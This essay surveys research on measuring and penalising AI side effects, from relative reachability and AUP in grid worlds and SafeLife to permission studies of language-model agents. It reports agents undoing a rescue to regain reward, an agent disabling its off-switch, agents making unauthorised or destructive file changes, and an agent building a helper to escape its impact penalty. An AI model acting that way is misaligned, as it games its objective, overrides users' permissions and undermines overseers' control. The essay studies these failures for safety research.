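A later method starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent a bonus for remaining able to do an unknown next task. If nothing happens by chance, and leaving out a factor for when the next task begins, the bonus is

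β × Σ F(*i*) × γ<sup>max(*n*, *n*′)</sup>

F(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, *n* is the number of steps the agent would need from the current state, and *n*′ is the number it would need from the baseline. If each of the four states on the landing is equally likely to be the next goal and β is 1, the bonus is 0.9025 with nothing changed and 0.4275 with the lamp broken, a difference of 0.475, the same as before. Krakovna and colleagues show that this method and relative reachability create the same incentives when chance plays no part.

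The reasoning behind the bonus is very close to that of the restaurant chef who avoids damaging the pans because nobody knows tomorrow's orders, although the chef was supposed to do this without a bonus.

### What would have happened anyway

On the landing, only the robot changes anything. Where other things also cause changes, the designer has to decide which ones to attribute to the agent, and each of the usual baselines can lead to wrong attributions.

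The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one test from the 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that uses relative reachability with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because no action can bring the sushi back once the customer has eaten it. The agent would try to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other people wanted.

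The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. It gives the agent no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But another test rewards the agent for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. In several versions of the test, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

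Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty for saving the vase then applies only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, comparing against this baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it. Designers therefore add a forecast of what would happen after each action if the agent then did nothing.

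Forecasts don't solve the whole problem, as another example in the 2020 paper shows. An agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the expected outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to a baseline that runs from the beginning. But since their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, it presumably brings back the incentive to undo a rescue.

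Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. People want the agent to close the door, because the draught is a side effect, but not to put the vase back, because saving it was the task. Comparing states can't distinguish the two actions without some information about what the task was for.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for it.

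Containment doesn't help with any of these choices. Even if the effects of eating the sushi stayed inside the restaurant, the designer would still have to decide whether to penalize the agent for the empty plate.

### From grid worlds to SafeLife

The first tests used grids with only a few dozen states, and Turner and colleagues tried AUP on five of them. With the stepwise baseline and a forecasting model, AUP passed all five, including one in which the agent should not disable its off-switch. A version without a model failed the off-switch test, because one step after disabling the switch, the agent's prospects looked much the same as if it had waited. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two of the five, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all if it used their design choices.

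The more interesting result is that five random auxiliary goals were enough. If the ability to reach one goal were unrelated to the ability to reach another, the experiment would have needed a huge number of goals before one happened to protect the right thing. This supports goal-independence, but with the same limitation as the Rubik's cube experiment: all the goals belonged to one agent in one small world. In a tiny grid, a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of almost any goal.

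The 2020 paper tested future tasks on similar grids. Without a baseline, the agent took the customer's sushi. With one, it left the sushi alone and avoided all the side effects in the three other worlds that the exact method could handle. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, which had three movable boxes. There, an agent whose bonus was estimated by a neural network still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

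*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offers a much harder test based on the Game of Life. The agent moves around a board and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns are often next to where it works, but they don't affect its reward. To score side effects, the researchers compare where green cells tend to be after the agent has finished with where they would have been without it. Moving a pattern a short distance adds little to the score, and less than creating or destroying one.

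In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The researchers also trained an agent with a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The percentages below are relative to an agent trained with the same learning method and no penalty.

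| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP | With the crude penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build among more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

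The crude penalty limited side effects well on the first three tasks because those boards mostly stayed still, so the agent caused nearly every changed cell. On the last task, the board changed by itself and the agent wandered erratically. AUP did much better there, but it needed a suitable weight, and with a high enough weight the agent stopped moving. The researchers also tested most agents on their training boards.

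In SafeLife, cells called spawners create new life only in the squares next to them, but the patterns can then spread across the board. The best strategy is to push crates around a spawner before starting work, so the agent has to build the barrier itself. In another test, the agent has to pass through one of two kinds of pattern, only one of which grows back after a disturbance. The agent's immediate effect is about the same in both, so it can't choose well by looking only at the squares it touches.

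### A truck, a beaver and a raccoon

AUP and relative reachability protect the agent's own abilities and rely on other people having similar ones. A tall robot that puts the sugar on a high shelf can still reach it, so both measures register little loss, but a shorter person can no longer reach the sugar to bake. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers what other agents can still do after a plan is complete.

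They distinguish three kinds of side effect. A plan has a *fluent side effect* for each true-or-false fact it changes when the goal doesn't require the change. It has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent can still reach the goal but its usual way of doing so no longer works.

In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither animal will step in oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. If it cleans the right squares, it blocks only one, though the raccoon may need a different route.

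To find such a plan, a program extends the planning problem:

1. The truck reaches its own goal, and the program saves the resulting state.
2. For each goal on a list, the planner tries to find a way for the relevant animal to reach it from the saved state.
3. If it finds one, this costs nothing. If it gives up, it pays a price set by the designer.
4. The program restores the saved state before trying the next goal.

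The optimal complete solution begins with a truck plan that blocks as little as possible. In the wildlife example, finding such a plan took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for an ordinary plan.

Klassen and colleagues also tried the simpler method of changing as few facts as possible. In the wildlife example, this reduced unnecessary changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In a problem about robots painting floor tiles, it reduced them from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan. Changing less can therefore be worse for others, even when everybody agrees on the list of facts. The simple method did help on some other problems, but a dozen small problems are too few to tell which outcome is typical.

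The better method depends on the designer's list of agents and goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt unlisted goals more in order to protect the listed ones. Their method also assumes that the other agents wait until the robot has finished, and it considers only one goal at a time after that.

### Permissions for language-model agents

Most recent work on language-model agents takes a more practical approach and measures whether an agent stayed within its permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines a side effect as any change the agent makes without the user's authorisation, apart from a few bookkeeping changes. If a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the plan and there are two such emails, the agent commits a violation if it changes anything before asking which one the user meant. This is easy to check, but it measures disobedience rather than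 harm, so an unauthorised comment on an internal ticket counts even if everyone finds it useful.

The results give some support to the idea that separate tasks are safer. Unauthorised changes occurred in 9.4% of runs when the item involved in the task was mostly unconnected to others, compared with 22.1% when it belonged to a chain of related items and 21.0% when related items were spread across several tools. The researchers call this an association because the tasks also differed in other ways. Telling agents to confirm actions first reduced violations by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

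A better interface can sometimes prevent harm without making the agent more cautious. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studied agents that look up customers by name. When two customers matched but the system returned only one, many agents changed the wrong person's account. Showing every match reduced the errors, but even a partly hidden listing revealed the other customer's street. In the best design, the agent sent the server the street that the user gave, and the server checked it. If the user was truthful, the agent could no longer change or reveal the wrong record, and it completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched.

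Files are harder to separate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of harm and exploits, 42% of which involved damage or leaks outside the agent's project. Agents often have good reasons to go outside it, because programs read settings from elsewhere and people work across several folders. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated nearly 60% of the incidents it examined as high or critical in severity. In 18 incidents, an agent lost or replaced a working feature while doing something unrelated. People are more likely to report serious damage, so neither collection shows how often agents cause it.

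Other researchers try to limit the worst outcomes directly. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a bound on the probability that an agent triggers an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, before its task ends. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers. It also adjusts the penalty's weight after each outcome.

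These methods are useful now because people can specify permissions, dangerous actions or overseers for a particular job. They aren't meant to provide the general definition of low impact that tailcalled asked about.

### One action, two descriptions

Suppose an agent renames a folder that holds 500 photographs. If an impact measure lists each folder's name and which folder each photograph is in, the agent has changed one variable. If it lists the full address of every photograph, the agent has changed 500. Deleting three photographs changes three variables under either description, so it counts as a larger change than the renaming under the first description and a much smaller one under the second. Both descriptions are accurate, but the new name matters only if somebody's programs look for the photographs at the old address.

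This affects any count of changed variables, including effect size, and reachability has the same weakness. In the lamp example, without discounting, breaking the lamp puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Now suppose the designer's model also distinguishes ten arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can move them from any arrangement to any other. There are still two states with an intact lamp, but there are now twenty with a broken one. Breaking the lamp therefore puts two of the 22 states out of reach, and the penalty falls to 0.09 even though the damage is the same.

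Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could give some states more weight than others and learn the weights from human feedback. That would probably solve the problem in the lamp example, but designers would again have to find out what people value.

A natural measure could avoid the problem if all capable planners arrived at the same variables. But a new kind of action can make the old variables inadequate, as with total cholesterol.

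### What useful subgoals leave out

Perhaps the measure could take its variables from the subgoals. Turner and colleagues suggest something similar for a factory robot. The designer first trains it to handle vases, clean, and make products, then uses those three skills as its auxiliary goals. On a more ambitious job, the robot would receive a penalty for anything that made one of these tasks harder, so the designer wouldn't have to list the possible accidents.

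This is a designed version of the restaurant argument, and it protects only what the trained tasks need. If swallows are nesting above the loading door, the robot can knock down the nest and keep all three of its abilities. Adding more tasks helps only if one of them needs the nest, and designers can overlook such things, just as nobody considered vultures when planning how to treat cattle.

Treating every possible state as a future goal would protect the nest, but also every scuff on the floor. The robot would avoid harmless changes as carefully as harmful ones, or the designer would lower the penalty's weight until the robot ignored both. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning from people which future tasks are likely. This is sensible, but someone must again decide what matters.

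### When a helper does the work

A penalty that measures the agent's own abilities has another weakness, whichever variables are chosen. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows in a series of grid worlds that an agent can get around such a penalty by building a helper. If the helper leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged, building it incurs little or no penalty. The helper can then do things the agent would have been penalized for, so the world may change as much as it would have without the penalty.

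This problem is worse for some versions of the penalty than for others. A penalty for losing abilities works better, because an agent that has to give the helper its own legs can no longer move. With the inaction baseline, the helper's actions also remain somewhat restricted. Armstrong built the examples by hand, mostly with a single auxiliary goal. More goals would add more constraints, though Armstrong expects a highly capable agent to find ways around those too. The underlying problem is that the penalty depends on the agent's future options, so the agent can sometimes lower it just by restricting those options.

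Assembling a robot helper in a workshop disturbs only a few parts on a bench, so every step would count as contained until the robot left the workshop. A measure based on effects in the world would have an advantage, because it could count everything the helper did as a delayed effect of building it. But the designer would need to forecast the helper's behavior, which is hard if the helper is capable.

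### Small harms and large benefits

Even a perfect measure of how far effects spread would be a poor measure of harm. If an agent changes the address on the wrong customer's account, it may affect only that customer, but their parcel still goes to somebody else's house. Vaccination, like the Kenyan cash transfers, also helps people who didn't receive it, and a penalty on spreading effects would penalize that help.

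Impact measures are meant to keep an agent from doing something enormous by mistake, not to recognise good outcomes, so losing some benefits may be acceptable. This defence works better for very large effects than for small ones, because a limit loose enough to allow a vaccination campaign would also allow a great many wrong parcel deliveries.

The next table sets out what any such measure has to settle.

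| What the measure needs | What designed penalties assume or do | What contained plans would add |
|---|---|---|
| A list of differences that count | The designer supplies states or goals | Boundaries between modules, if different planners would draw the same ones |
| A world to compare with | The designer chooses a baseline | Nothing |
| A forecast of the results | The agent has a simulator or learns a model | Fewer things to forecast |
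| A choice of whose needs to protect | The agent's abilities stand in for other people's, or the designer lists other agents | Protection for needs that many plans share |
| A way to count helpers and many small changes | No general solution | Some help while effects fade, none when they grow |
| An exchange rate between impact and success | The designer sets a weight | Nothing |

So a natural measure of impact would work only if the modules were the same for everyone, the shared needs covered nearly everything that matters, and effects faded before they added up. It would still need a baseline and a weight. The designed penalties depend on a weaker form of the second condition, since AUP works only if protecting some goals tends to protect others. They depend less on containment, and AUP did fairly well on SafeLife boards where effects spread.

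Containment would be more useful for making a designed penalty practical to compute. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, so Krakovna and colleagues could run it only on small grids. Twenty objects with two positions each, such as lamps and doors, have about a million possible states and a trillion pairs of states. If the objects fell into four groups of five that never affected each other, each group would have 32 states, and the agent could get the same information from 4 × 32² = 4,096 pairs. If the groups were weakly linked, the answer would be approximate, and somebody would still have to check that the links were weak.
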